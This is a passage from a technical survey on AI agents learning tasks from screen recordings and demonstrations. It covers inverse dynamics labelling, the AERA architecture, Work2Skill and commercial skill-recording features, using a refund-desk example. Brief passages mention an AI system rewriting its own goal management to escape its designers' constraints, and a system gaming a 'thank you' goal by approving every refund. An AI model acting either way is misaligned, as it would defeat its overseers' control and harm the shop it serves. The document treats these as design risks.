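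Another approach is to find features that stay the same in every view. Time-contrastive networks learn them from several cameras filming the same event. They are trained to give similar codes to frames filmed at the same moment from different cameras, and different codes to frames a little apart in time, even if those frames look alike. The learner then gets more reward the closer its codes are to the demonstrator's. The cameras must be synchronized, and the learner must keep pace with the demonstrator. In the GAIfO experiments, the approach did badly at hopping and walking, perhaps because those movements repeat and the method requires a particular state at each moment.

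A difference in bodies is harder to handle, because a wheeled robot, for example, can follow a person across a room but not up the stairs. One response is to match only how often each state occurs and ignore the order. Burnwal and colleagues show how this can fail, using a demonstrator that moves clockwise round a circle. A learner going anticlockwise visits the same places equally often, so it gets a perfect score while moving in the opposite direction. Matching transitions between states is safer, with an inverse model used to find those the learner can't make. The model outputs "none" when none of the learner's actions could produce the recorded change, and the system drops demonstrations that it can't follow.

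Careful camera placement can avoid part of the problem. *Giving Robots a Hand* (2023) teaches robots from human video filmed with an eye-in-hand camera, which moves with the hand or gripper. If an object drifts to the right of the picture, the hand is moving left, whether it belongs to a person or a robot. The inverse model learns from the robot's own undirected play and then labels the human video with actions. Researchers can measure its accuracy on held-back play data, but on the human video they can only judge whether the predicted actions look sensible, because there are no recorded robot actions to compare them with. The head-mounted cameras that factory workers wear lack this link between picture and hand, because the head can turn while the hand stays still.

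### Computer use from online videos

Differences in viewpoint and body matter less on a computer, where people and AI agents use the same screens, pointer and keyboard. Online tutorials also avoid the cost of labelling by hand. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that one set of 22,000 hand-labelled computer tasks took six months and cost more than 32,000 dollars.

Their project, led from Google, began with a program that opened web pages and clicked, scrolled and typed on them at random. In three and a half days it collected about 600,000 transitions with known actions. An inverse model trained on these takes two consecutive screenshots and predicts which of six basic actions links them: click, release, scroll, type, wait or move. Where necessary, it also predicts a position or the text typed. The researchers used it to label 53,125 YouTube tutorials covering 69 applications.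 They then trained small models on the labelled videos and gave larger models three relevant examples from them before each task.

The results below are success rates, in percent, on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of everyday tasks on an Ubuntu desktop. TongUI is an earlier labelling method, which the researchers applied to the same videos.

| Model | Use of the videos | No videos | TongUI labels | Watch and Learn labels |
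|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-VL 7B | Training | 1.9 | 5.4 | 13.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Training | 27.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | Examples | 21.8 | 21.1 | 24.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Examples | 43.9 | 43.4 | 45.5 |

Training on inaccurate action labels can make a model worse. On a test set of web transitions, Watch and Learn's inverse model got 91.7% of actions completely right, compared with 72.3% for TongUI. UI-TARS performed worse after training on TongUI's labels than it had with no videos. Its score also fell on a benchmark of Windows tasks, from 18.1% to 12.9%, whereas training on Watch and Learn's labels raised it to 24.0%.

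The larger models gained nothing from video frames alone. They improved when Song and colleagues added the inferred actions, and improved again when Gemini 2.5 Flash, another AI model, wrote a reason for each action. The reasons accounted for more than half of the total gain, even though Gemini had guessed them and nobody had asked the people in the videos for theirs. The gains were small. Claude 4 Sonnet's gain of 1.6 points amounts to about six tasks. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how much tutorials would help the strongest models of late 2026.

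Lu and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong and Alibaba began with real logs of people using computers. Their system finds when each action starts and ends in a video, then works out where the person clicked or what they typed. It extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 tutorials. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on human-labelled examples completed 9.3% of OSWorld-Verified tasks. Training first on half of the video data raised this to 13.3%, and using all of it raised it to nearly 16%. The video-trained model also improved when its limit rose from 20 steps to 50, while the other model stayed at 9.3%.

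Both projects ran into the refund desk's Ctrl+Enter problem. Watch and Learn has no label for keyboard shortcuts because its web data rarely captured them. Where several sequences of input would look the same on screen, it chooses the simplest. Song and colleagues argue that this loses little, as most shortcuts have an equivalent button or menu item. VideoAgentTrek's training logs included key presses, but it found only 8% of the key presses in test recordings, compared with 76% of clicks. More labelled examples might help a little, but a key press that leaves no distinctive trace on the screen will stay hard to detect. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* acknowledges this limit and claims to recover only the inputs that are "visually implied by the frames".

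Test-set accuracy probably also overstates how well these systems perform. Watch and Learn reports 91.7% accuracy on web pages visited by the same program that produced its training data, but its tutorials also show desktop software. Even at that rate, if errors are independent, a sequence of ten actions has only a 42% chance of being entirely right. Lu and colleagues had people check 500 inferred actions from real tutorials, and 66% were plausible explanations of what happened on screen. The benchmark gains show that a policy can learn from labels this noisy, but the labels would be poor evidence of what a particular clerk did on a particular request.

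Developers are nonetheless extending the approach to far more video. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, a company announcement from February 2026, introduces FDM-1, a model trained on part of an 11-million-hour collection of screen recordings. The collection is more than 150 times the size of OpenAI's clean Minecraft set, and an inverse dynamics model again supplied the labels. The company says FDM-1 can explore complex websites, carry out sequences of steps in design software and drive a real car. It can also take in almost two hours of video at once, enough to cover the 34 minutes between the architect's upload and redrawing in the KOLAB recordings.

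## How the AERA system builds and discards causal hypotheses

Inferring a missing action can show that the clerk clicked "pay", but not why. AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture) is a design for systems that form explicit hypotheses about what causes what. Nivel and colleagues used it to build the agent that watched two people hold an interview and then took over either role. An AERA system adds a hypothesis when its existing ones fail to predict something relevant to its goals. It scores each hypothesis against later events and deletes those that predict poorly.

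"Autocatalytic" means that the system's parts produce new parts. "Endogenous" means that its behaviour comes from its own goals and operation, with no outside operator directly in control. "Reflective" means that it can use records of its own operation as data. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (Johnston, 2023) reviews systems that start with little knowledge and build the rest from experience, much as the psychologist Jean Piaget thought children do. An early system by Gary Drescher stored knowledge in units of context, action and result, such as a hand being at one position, moving back, and then being at another. AERA's units have only two parts, and the system stores the context separately.

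### Facts and models

A fact in AERA consists of an event, a likelihood between 0 and 1, and the time interval during which the system takes the event to hold. A counter-fact records that the system did not observe the event in that interval. The simplest events have the form "entity, property, value", such as "order 512, status, open".

Several facts can form a composite state, such as an order being open while a receipt is on the desk. The composite state holds only while all its parts do. If the order is open from 0:00 to 0:50 and the receipt is on the desk from 0:30 to 1:10, the composite state lasts from 0:30 to 0:50. Its likelihood equals that of its least likely part.

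A model is AERA's unit of hypothesis. It links a left-hand pattern, the supposed cause, to a right-hand pattern, the supposed effect. A pattern is a fact with variables in place of particular values. One model for the refund desk might be:

clerk clicks "pay" on order X at time T → order X is "paid" at time T + 1 second.

The system can run the same model forwards or backwards. If it detects a click, it runs the model forwards and predicts that the order will soon be paid. If its goal is a paid order, it runs the model backwards and proposes the click as a sub-goal. If it detects a paid order but no click, it runs the model backwards and assumes that somebody clicked, which is the job of an inverse dynamics model. A second model for Ctrl+Enter would produce a second assumption, that somebody pressed those keys.

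Equations called guards fill in the values. Here the forward guard adds one second to the time of the click, and the backward guard subtracts one second from the time of the payment.

The output of one model can be the input of the next, so short models can form long chains. The likelihood of a prediction is the product of the reliabilities of the models that led to it. For example, three models with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give a likelihood of about 0.65. The likelihood therefore falls quickly along a long chain of unreliable models.

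### Preconditions and plans

Clicking "pay" does nothing if the till is locked. AERA handles such exceptions with preconditions. A precondition is a separate model whose right-hand side is another model being run. A positive precondition allows the other model to run, and a negative one blocks it. If both kinds apply, AERA compares the most likely positive precondition with the most likely negative one.

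Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture*, list models that an early prototype learned about its own simulated hand. Four of them, put into words, are:

| Model | Left-hand pattern | Right-hand pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Move | The system commands the hand to go to place P | The hand is at P |
| Grab | The system commands the hand to grab | Object X is attached to the hand |
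| Precondition for grab | The hand and X are in the same place | The "grab" model can run |
| Link | X is attached to the hand | X is wherever the hand is |

Suppose the goal is to have a cube at the other end of the table. AERA works backwards from this goal. The cube will move with the hand if it is attached to the hand, a grab command will attach it, and the command will work if the hand is already at the cube. AERA combines the models behind these steps into a plan that no single model contains, which is to move the hand to the cube, grab it and move the hand to the other end of the table.

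The prototype learned these four models by issuing random commands to its own hand, before it had watched anyone. The designers later removed the code for this practice and gave the final agent ready-made models of what its basic commands do.

A system with thousands of models can't follow every chain, so AERA ranks the work. It gives each fact, prediction or goal an urgency based on the time left before its deadline:

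urgency = 1 − (time left) / (longest time left for any item + U),

where U is a positive constant. If two predictions have 2 and 8 seconds left, and U is 2 seconds, their urgencies are 0.8 and 0.2. AERA multiplies urgency by likelihood to get an expected value. With likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.9, the predictions have expected values of 0.40 and 0.18, so the nearer one ranks higher even though it is less likely to come true. The priority of running a model forwards also depends on how much the model has contributed to the system's current goals.

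Before committing to a sub-goal, the system predicts what would happen if it achieved that sub-goal. For example, paying every request immediately would shorten the queue, but another learned model may predict that the till would run out of cash. If keeping cash in the till has the higher expected value, the system drops the plan. This check uses the same learned models as the plan, so the system can miss a conflict if it lacks the relevant model.

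### From an unexpected event to a hypothesis

AERA looks for a new hypothesis when it reaches a goal without having predicted it, or when a prediction fails. A system that is only watching still has goals, so it can learn when somebody else achieves one of them.

Whenever AERA creates a goal or prediction, it starts a program that stores relevant events until the deadline. Take the refund from the earlier timeline, in which the clerk clicked "pay" at 0:50, after the supervisor's remark and the receipt check. Suppose the system's goal was for the customer to get the money, and no model predicted that this would happen. Nivel and colleagues describe the search that follows:

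1. If an existing model predicted the success after all, the system stops, because there is nothing to explain.
2. It discards events that have already set off a model or become part of a composite state.
3. It sorts the remaining events by time.
4. It tries to build a new model from each remaining event, with that event on the left and the success on the right.

AERA starts building a model by replacing specific values with variables. "The clerk clicks 'pay' on order 512" becomes "the clerk clicks 'pay' on order X", and "the customer for order 512 receives 40 dollars" becomes "the customer for order X receives P dollars". If the chosen event overlaps in time with others, the system combines them into one composite state. For instance, the supervisor began speaking while the clerk was still opening the order, so those two events would form a single candidate cause.

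AERA next has to account for every variable. The order number X appears on both sides of the model, but the click does not determine the amount, P. The system first looks for an equation that would supply P. If it finds none, it goes back to the next older event, the receipt check, which shows the amount for order X. It then builds a second model in which "the receipt for order X shows P dollars" allows the first model to run, making the receipt check a positive precondition. AERA has arrived at something like the clerk's rule, but only because the receipt supplied a missing number, and its search does not represent the clerk's worry about fraud.

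Finally, the system deletes any model that does not determine when its predicted effect should occur, because a prediction without a deadline could never fail.

AERA searches in much the same way after a failed prediction, but it builds the new model to explain why an old one failed. If the clerk clicks "pay" and no payment follows, AERA may add an earlier event, such as "the supervisor locks the till", as a negative precondition on the payment model.

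AERA puts more effort into this search when its predictions get worse. For each class of prediction, it compares the current success rate with the best rate so far. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 gives the search twice the priority of a fall from 0.9 to 0.8, provided both exceed a set minimum. The system therefore spends little effort on events that have always been unpredictable.

The stored events may not include the real cause. In Nivel and colleagues' account of the architecture, the system keeps only events from a limited period, which they set at five seconds for social interaction. The supervisor's remark ended 20 seconds before the click, so the system would not keep it. Most of the stored events must also share at least one value with the goal or prediction, such as the order number, which "That's fine" doesn't mention. A second type of search drops this requirement so that the system can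 learn, for example, that an alarm comes before a flashing light. This search considers only events that several of the ordinary searches have stored, because otherwise there would be too many candidates to test.

### Testing hypotheses by prediction

Each time a model makes a prediction, AERA starts a prediction monitor, which gathers evidence for and against the predicted event until the deadline. The item of evidence with the highest likelihood decides the result. If there is no evidence either way, the prediction counts as a failure. The event may have happened while AERA was too busy to process it, so AERA can give the resulting counter-fact a likelihood below 1. When a prediction fails, AERA also cancels any predictions that depended on it.

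Nivel and colleagues define a model's reliability as

reliability = e⁺ / (e + 1),

where e is the number of predictions tested and e⁺ is the number that came true. This equals the success rate, e⁺/e, multiplied by e/(e + 1), which measures experience and approaches 1 as tests accumulate.

| Predictions tested | Correct | Success rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
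| 9 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The added 1 keeps a model with one lucky success from outranking one that has done well for a long time. AERA can therefore add guesses freely, because a new model has little influence on the system's behaviour until it has a record of success.

AERA suspends a model when its reliability falls below one threshold and deletes it if its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold. A suspended model still makes predictions, and AERA still checks them, but active models cannot use them. If the suspended model's reliability recovers, it becomes active again.

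This method responds slowly when a well-tested model stops working. Suppose the thresholds for suspension and deletion are 0.4 and 0.2, and the shop changes its software after a model has been right 90 times out of 100. By the formula alone, the model would have to fail 125 times in a row before suspension and 350 before deletion. To shorten the delay, AERA scales the record down to a fixed number of tests when deciding whether to suspend or restore a model. The architecture report also says that if a model with a long, good record starts failing, the system assumes that circumstances have changed and suspends the model without lowering its rating. A model of how the usual supervisor behaves could then be kept while a substitute fills in for a fortnight.

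AERA tests preconditions in a similar way. When a precondition blocks a model, the model still makes a prediction that only its monitor can use. If that prediction comes true, the precondition was too strict, and the system looks for a better one.

### The bus to the university

Nivel and colleagues illustrate the process with a system that has to learn which buses go to Reykjavik University. It begins with an overly general model in which any bus goes there, whatever its colour, line number or licence plate. It then observes four buses, all yellow.

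| Bus | Line | Licence plate | Went to the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | SX445 | Yes |
| 2 | 19 | KH203 | Yes |
| 3 | 14 | PK238 | No |
| 4 | 15 | UH714 | No |

After the first success, the system stores a positive precondition that matches only a yellow bus on line 19 with plate SX445. The second bus differs only in its plate. The system stores that case too, and adds a more general precondition that replaces the plate with a variable, so it matches any yellow bus on line 19. The general precondition covers both successes, so its reliability is 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3.

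The third bus goes elsewhere, so the system stores a negative precondition for a yellow bus on line 14 with plate PK238. The fourth bus differs from the third in both line and plate. The system replaces both values with variables to form a new negative precondition, "yellow, any line, any plate", meaning that no yellow bus goes to the university. It accounts for two of the four observations, so its reliability is 2/(4 + 1), or 2/5. The line 19 precondition also accounts for two of the four, so its reliability falls to 2/5 as well.

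The line 19 precondition hasn't been wrong, though. Its score fell because the example counts all four buses in the denominator, including two to which the precondition did not apply. The score would still be 2/3 under the ordinary formula for models, which counts only a model's own predictions. A reliability of 2/5 therefore does not mean that a bus on line 19 has a 40% chance of reaching the university.

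The two general preconditions also conflict, since "any yellow bus" includes yellow buses on line 19. AERA detects that one is a special case of the other and adds another model that blocks the negative precondition for line 19. If later buses follow the same pattern, the preconditions tied to single plates will rarely apply, and AERA will discard them and keep the general ones.

The system learns to ignore the licence plate when it uses this knowledge to plan a trip. Working backwards from its goal, it needs a yellow bus, on line 19, with some unspecified plate. AERA gives zero expected value to a sub-goal with an unspecified value, so the system doesn't look for a plate. But the original model can't run without one, so it makes no prediction. When the system still reaches the university on a yellow line 19 bus, this unpredicted success triggers a new search, which produces a model containing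 only colour and line number. This model covers what previously took four models, and the system has less to look for and less to compute.

The plate varied across the four observations while the result stayed the same, but every bus was yellow, so the colour stays in the model. These observations can't show whether a red bus on line 19 would go to the university.

### What the designers supply

AERA's designers write a "seed" for each area of work, containing the knowledge the system needs to start learning. The seed for the first interview task contained four commands (move a hand, grab, release and point), models of what these commands do, and categories such as object type, colour, speech and a person's role. It also contained the top-level goals, such as "pleasing the interviewer", which the designers defined as getting the interviewer to say "thank you" or ask another question.

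Some top-level goals describe things that no sensor can detect, such as "keep operating successfully". The designers therefore add a hand-written model that links such a goal to something observable. They also prevent the system from rewriting the part of itself that manages its goals, because such changes could let it escape their constraints.

A seed for the refund desk would need commands for clicking and speaking, categories for orders and receipts, and a goal. The goal would be as hard to choose as a reward. For example, if the goal were to hear customers say "thank you", the system might approve every refund.

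Nivel and colleagues counted 5 built-in models and states in the prototype and 16 learned ones, so the system had learned 76% of the total. But the programmers had rewritten 8 of the learned ones by hand, because the programs that interpreted speech had to refer to them by name. Counting those 8 as built in reduces the learned share to 38%. The designers conceded that this greatly reduced the expected engineering benefit for tasks that involve speech.

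### When the earlier event is not the cause

AERA finds candidate causes by a rule of thumb that Nivel and colleagues state as "time precedence indicates causality". They describe the resulting explanations as closer to guesses than proofs, and rely on testing to remove the bad ones. Testing works well against coincidences. If the clerk coughed before one payment, AERA might form a model in which coughing causes payment, but after ten coughs and one payment, the model's reliability would be 1/11, or 0.09.

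The method works much less well when a third event causes both the supposed cause and its supposed effect. Suppose a long queue, which the camera does not show, leads the supervisor to open a second till and then to approve refunds without asking questions. The system learns that opening the second till leads to quick approval, and its prediction is right 19 times out of 19, for a reliability of 0.95. When it later takes over the clerk's job on a quiet afternoon, it opens the second till to get a refund approved, but the supervisor asks the usual questions because there is no long queue.

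This one failure lowers the model's reliability only to 19/21, or 0.90. The formula weights it the same as any other failed prediction, even though an intervention is much better evidence about causes than another hour of watching. The failure would also start a search for a negative precondition, but that search couldn't find queue length, because the system never observed it.

The designers acknowledge this weakness, writing that hidden causation is "difficult for the current system to figure out", as are relations such as similarity that no single event displays. Thórisson later wrote in *The ‘Explanation Hypothesis’ in General Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) that a learner's models represent relationships between correlated sensations. He argues that general learning also requires the learner to produce explanations for itself, with causal relations represented explicitly. Every AERA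 model explicitly represents cause and effect, but when the system only watches, its evidence for them is still the order in which things happened.

AERA is also limited by the kinds of equation it can discover. Its guards are linear, of the form y = ax + b, and it finds them by fitting a few templates to the observed values. One template gives a new position as the old position plus speed multiplied by time. Another multiplies a value by a constant, and another adds a constant. A single example often fits more than one template. If a customer returns a 50-dollar item and receives 45 dollars, the shop may be keeping 10% or a flat 5 dollars. A 100-dollar return would show which, since the refund would be 90 dollars with the percentage fee and 95 with the flat fee. The system can approximate a curve by applying linear steps repeatedly, but a fee with a minimum and a maximum has no single linear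 formula.

The method in the bus example also handles thresholds poorly. One hypothesis about the clerk was that requests above 100 dollars go to the supervisor. The method either keeps an exact value or replaces it with a variable that matches anything, so requests for 120 and 150 dollars would produce a model in which the amount doesn't matter. The architecture report describes a better method for this case, in which each model keeps a range of values for which it has worked and makes unpublished trial predictions outside that range. If a trial succeeds, the range expands to include the new value. A model that began with a 120-dollar request could expand to cover requests from 101 dollars up, and failed trials at 80 and 95 dollars would not lower that limit.

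AERA's existing models also influence which causal hypotheses it forms. The system is less likely to store an event that has played no part in useful predictions or goals, and only stored events can become candidate causes. New kinds of event get a small chance of attention, but only when there is spare computing power. When the system is busy, it may therefore overlook a cause it could have observed.

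The 2013 system could not initiate tests of doubtful models. It learned only when a goal succeeded or a prediction failed unexpectedly, so a false model that continued to predict well would go unchallenged. OpenAERA's current *Methodology* page describes a later version that learns causal models by performing experiments. Nivel and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee that the original system would achieve its goals or stay within its designers' constraints, and called this a severe limitation for critical uses.

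## Turning a recording into a written procedure

AERA's learned models are explicit, but a shop manager would struggle to read or correct one. A system can instead write its hypothesis about the clerk's method as ordinary instructions, so that anyone who knows the job can spot a wrong step and change it before the system acts.

### Programming by demonstration

The idea of turning a recording into a procedure is much older than today's language models. In programming by demonstration, software records a user performing a task and turns the recording into a procedure that it can repeat on new material. The hard part is deciding which details of the example belong to the procedure. Lieberman and Maulsby (1996) faced this problem in designing "instructible agents", programs that learn by watching a user work on examples, by listening to the user's comments and by asking questions.

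To find out how people would teach such an agent, a researcher hid behind a screen and pretended to be one, under the name Turvy. One task was to put a heading above each of 18 bibliography entries, consisting of the first author's surname and the last two digits of the year, such as "[Agre 88]". In a composite dialogue drawn from two real users, the user copies "Agre" and types "88". Turvy treats "88" as fixed text and offers to type it above the next entry, which has a different date. Turvy also assumes that the surname is the word before the first colon. That rule works for an entry with one author but picks the second author when there are two. Later, "van Lehn" causes another mistake because the surname has two words.

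Four entries served as examples, and Turvy then made nearly all the edits to the other 14, with an average of four mistakes for the user to correct. Turvy was a person, so this shows how much teaching the task needs, not what 1996 software could do. Lieberman and Maulsby concluded that an agent should offer a guess instead of asking the user for a reason. When Turvy asked what was different about "van Lehn", the user said only "Hmm", but she could answer when Turvy suggested looking for a lowercase word.

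A language model can already recognize surnames and dates, so it needs less of this teaching. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, tested when a demonstration still helps. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 three attempts at each of 85 Google Slides tasks and counted a task as passed if at least two attempts succeeded. On 43 vaguely worded tasks, such as making a slide "look more professional", the model passed 33 with no demonstration, 37 with a flat list of recorded clicks and keystrokes, and 39 with the same steps grouped under named subgoals, such as "Open text box tool". On the 42 precisely worded tasks, it passed 36 or 37 in all three conditions.

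Demonstrations therefore helped when the request did not specify the method, as is usually the case at a refund desk. The evidence for grouping the steps is weaker, since the model succeeded on only two more tasks with grouped steps than with a flat list. Adding the conditions expected before and after each subgoal did not improve results further, but the model wrote its whole plan at once and so could not check those conditions along the way.

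### How Work2Skill writes a skill

*Work2Skill* (October 2026) describes a system that turns a recording of someone using a computer into a "skill", a text file of instructions that an AI agent reads before doing the task.

Its recording software, WorkRecorder, captures the screen as video and logs mouse and keyboard events on the same timeline. Where possible, it also reads the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen controls that applications provide for tools such as screen readers. A click at certain coordinates then becomes "Left Click push button - Calendar", linked to an image and a moment in the video. At the refund desk, this would show whether the clerk clicked "pay" or "refuse", provided the shop's software labels its buttons. Some labels may be wrong, because WorkRecorder can fill in a missing label from the nearest suitable accessibility event within three seconds.

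An AI model then writes the skill:

1. It reads the task instruction that the demonstrator was following.
2. It reads the action log and looks at images from the start, the critical moments and the end.
3. If something is unclear, such as whether a click took effect, it extracts frames from that part of the video.
4. It drafts the skill, returns to the recording to fill any gaps, and revises.
5. It rereads the final version and runs a program that checks the file's format and whether the model took certain required steps.

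A model that can inspect evidence on demand doesn't have to load a whole recording at once. In one run, GPT-5.5 made 30 tool calls, looked at 22 images and sampled a 156-second video twice.

The model also follows a written policy that addresses the problem of Turvy's "88". The model must replace names, dates and other values from the recording with descriptions such as "the requested party size". It must keep formulas, thresholds, quantities and any necessary order of steps, and leave out screen coordinates and stray clicks. If the evidence is incomplete, the skill must give the agent something visible to check or state the limitation.

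One of the recorded tasks was to book a table for ten at a restaurant, find three other restaurants in the Scranton area as fallbacks, save the top two as favourites and then confirm the booking. The skill that GPT-5.5 wrote contains:

- **Rules:** the fallbacks must not include the main restaurant, and the favourites are the first two suitable ones in the ranked list.
- **Dependencies:** the agent must carry the same date and party size into every search, and must not confirm the main booking until it has dealt with the fallbacks.
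- **Completion checks:** the agent must open "My Reservations", compare the details with the request and make sure that both favourites are still saved.

The skill also has the agent look for "Scranton-area" restaurants every time. This detail came from the example, and the policy did not keep it out of the general procedure.

In Work2Skill, somebody tells the model what the demonstrator was trying to do, so the model only has to work out how they did it. A system watching the refund desk might lack this advantage.

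### What the skills achieved

The researchers used WorkRecorder to build WorkDemo-350, a collection of 350 demonstrations totaling about 8.5 hours. Of these, 64 cover the Bounded Action tasks in MyPCBench, a benchmark of everyday personal and office work, and 286 cover tasks from OSWorld-Verified. The researchers discarded any demonstration that was incomplete or ended in the wrong result.

Four models each wrote skills from the recordings and then attempted the same tasks with those skills. For comparison, the models also attempted the tasks with no skill and with guidance from two other methods: ShowUI-Aloha, which describes each recorded action in turn, and Demo2Tutorial, which writes a tutorial. The scores below are out of 100 and include partial credit.

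| Benchmark | Model | No skill | ShowUI-Aloha | Demo2Tutorial | Work2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyPCBench | GPT-5.5 | 74.73 | 77.48 | 75.25 | 85.27 |
| MyPCBench | Opus 4.8 | 81.53 | 79.27 | 81.28 | 86.20 |
| MyPCBench | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.38 | 37.69 | 40.61 | 44.56 |
| MyPCBench | Qwen3.5-9B | 24.27 | 26.61 | 27.75 | 34.11 |
| OSWorld-Verified | GPT-5.5 | 74.47 | 72.57 | 80.32 | 81.97 |
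| OSWorld-Verified | Opus 4.8 | 79.23 | 78.91 | 80.66 | 82.34 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 32.52 | 31.08 | 33.93 | 36.36 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Qwen3.5-9B | 27.48 | 24.81 | 26.45 | 33.41 |

Work2Skill scored highest in every row of the results table. Compared with using no skill, it raised scores by 4.67 to 10.54 points on MyPCBench and by 3.11 to 7.50 points on OSWorld-Verified. ShowUI-Aloha's action-by-action descriptions lowered all four models' scores on OSWorld-Verified, so a literal account of someone's actions can be worse than no account. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the other methods, though, because the researchers removed the images from Demo2Tutorial's tutorials and the observations and reasoning from ShowUI-Aloha's output to give every method the same text-only format. Work2Skill also used more tokens in some cases. For GPT-5.5 on MyPCBench, writing a skill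 took about 335,000 tokens on average, nearly twice as many as with either other method.

The gain was smallest for Opus 4.8, which was also the best model without skills. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list two newer versions of Opus, which may gain less from such instructions.

Even with skills, GPT-5.5 fully completed only 31 of the 64 MyPCBench tasks, up from 15 without them, although each skill came from a successful demonstration of the same task. Better instructions would not fix all of these failures. When Qwen3.5-9B used skills written by GPT-5.5, its score rose only from 34.11 to 36.66, so its main difficulty was carrying out the instructions. Some skills may also be wrong, because Work2Skill never tries out a procedure while writing it, and its final check does not cover whether the procedure works.

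The researchers also changed all 64 MyPCBench tasks and reused the original skills. Scores were 3.93 to 8.64 points higher than with no skill. In one changed task, the agent had to book a flight to a different city on a different day. In another, it had to select the two smallest investments in an account instead of the three largest. The new instruction stated the new rule in each case, so the skill probably helped the agent navigate the software more than it helped with judgement, which is mostly what a refund clerk's skill consists of.

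The quality of the evidence made a large difference. Without the still images linked to each action, GPT-5.5's score on MyPCBench fell by 10.63 points, to no better than its score with no skill, even though the model could still have sampled the same moments from the video. Removing the labels of the on-screen controls lowered the score by at least 5 points, as did removing the key log and the markings on the images.

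Two other projects rely less on a model interpreting the recording by itself. In *OmegaUse-SOP* (2026), people add specialist guidance as the system turns expert recordings into written operating procedures. The paper reports better task completion in software for designing solar power systems. *Syll* (2026) keeps the demonstration available during the task, so its agent can compare the current screen with the recorded path and decide whether to continue, wait or repair a step.

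### Programs without words

Work2Skill depends on a model that already has concepts such as buttons and bookings. In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether a system could discover its own basic operations by watching. They call this problem Learning to Theorize.

The learner sees pairs of observations, x before a change and y after it. A hidden program turns one into the other by applying a sequence of basic operations, z₁ to z_K:

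y = f_{z_K}( … f_{z₂}( f_{z₁}(x) ) … ).

The learner is not told what the operations are, how many there are or which pairs share a program. ILPO, the earlier method that assigns codes to changes before learning the actions, gives each recorded step a single code. The Neural Theorizer (NEO) can represent one change as a sequence of several codes. It encodes x as an internal state, chooses a code that should bring the state closer to y, applies that code and repeats. The same network applies the codes in every example, which encourages each code to stand for one reusable operation.

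NEO also has to decide where to stop. For each number of steps k, it compares its prediction ŷ_k with y and chooses the k that minimises

λᵏ × error(y, ŷ_k).

A λ above 1 penalises longer programs. Suppose λ is 1.1 and the error is 0.2000 after two steps, 0.0100 after three and 0.0095 after four. The penalised errors are 0.242, 0.0133 and 0.0139, so NEO selects three steps, because the fourth reduces the error too little to offset the added penalty.

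This preference for short programs has to be set carefully. In one test, a λ of 1.2 led NEO to treat whole combinations of operations as single units, and its programs transferred poorly to new examples. Values of 1.0 and 0.8, which don't penalise length, gave programs of about the right length. NEO failed completely without the training requirement that every intermediate state correspond to a possible observation.

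To test whether a program is a general rule, the researchers have NEO infer it from one pair and apply it to a different starting point. This is a stricter test than reproducing the original y, because a learner that stored "order 512 ends with a 40-dollar payment" could reproduce that refund but would not be able to handle order 513.

In the simplest trial, an object moved around a 10-by-10 grid. Training used programs of one to three moves and covered only a third of the possible combinations. NEO's programs transferred correctly in 93% of cases for unseen combinations and in 85% for longer programs of up to eight moves. A method that used one code for each whole change got 98% on familiar combinations and zero on new ones. Another, which described each change with a list of continuous values, reproduced 43% of the new changes but transferred none of them, because its description contained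 information about the particular answer.

Arithmetic, where the operations were multiplying by 2, 3, 5 and 7, was harder. Explaining one test pair, 73 and 273,750, takes six multiplications. On programs longer than those in training, NEO was right 2 to 4% of the time. When it sampled 1,024 candidate programs and took a majority vote, it was right 52 to 71% of the time, depending on how many combinations it had trained on. So it had learned useful operations but often failed to combine them correctly on the first attempt.

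A newer test from the same group shows how far this is from learning an office job. *BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026) sets up eight levels of increasingly complex changes to coloured shapes on a grid, and learners must score at least 80% to pass each level. All seven methods tested, including NEO, stalled within the first two levels. They had trouble finding reusable operations, combining several of them, and working out which object each applied to. The last problem would matter at a refund desk with several orders open.

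NEO's programs are also hard for people to correct. The codes have no names, and the researchers acknowledge that a code may not match a human concept or a real cause. Someone would have to run a code on several examples to find out that it means, for instance, "move left".

### Recorded skills in Claude and Codex

Commercial products instead show the user a draft in plain language. In July 2026, Android Authority reported that Anthropic was adding such a feature to Claude Cowork, a tool that lets its AI model Claude carry out tasks on a user's computer. Anthropic had introduced a simpler version for the Chrome browser in December 2025.

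Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* describes a Cowork feature that drafts skills from screen recordings. The user starts a recording on a Mac and does the task as usual for up to about 10 minutes. Claude receives the screen video, clicks, typing and, if the microphone is on, the user's voice. It then proposes a new skill or a change to an existing one. The user can read the text before saving or dismissing it, and can edit saved skills later.

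Anthropic advises users to talk as they work so they can explain "why you skip a step or how you choose between two options". At the refund desk, the clerk could say, "I'm paying this one because she's already approved it." Anthropic keeps only a set of screenshots afterwards, not the video or audio. If someone questioned a rule based on this explanation a month later, they could check the screenshots but could not listen to the clerk again.

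OpenAI's *Record & Replay* describes a similar feature for Codex, the company's AI agent, also on Macs. The resulting skill covers when to use it, what information it needs, which steps to follow and how to verify the result. OpenAI recommends telling Codex beforehand which inputs may vary, which would have prevented Turvy's mistake with "88". It also recommends editing the skill afterwards to add "hidden preferences", such as naming conventions and decision points. Both companies rely on the user to supply information that isn't visible on the screen. Neither company states in its instructions how often the finished skills work.

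### A skill for the refund desk

Suppose the recording of ten requests from the behavioural cloning example also includes sound, and the supervisor agrees aloud to the one large refund that the clerk pays. All ten receipts are genuine. A model might write the following skill, shown beside the evidence for each line.

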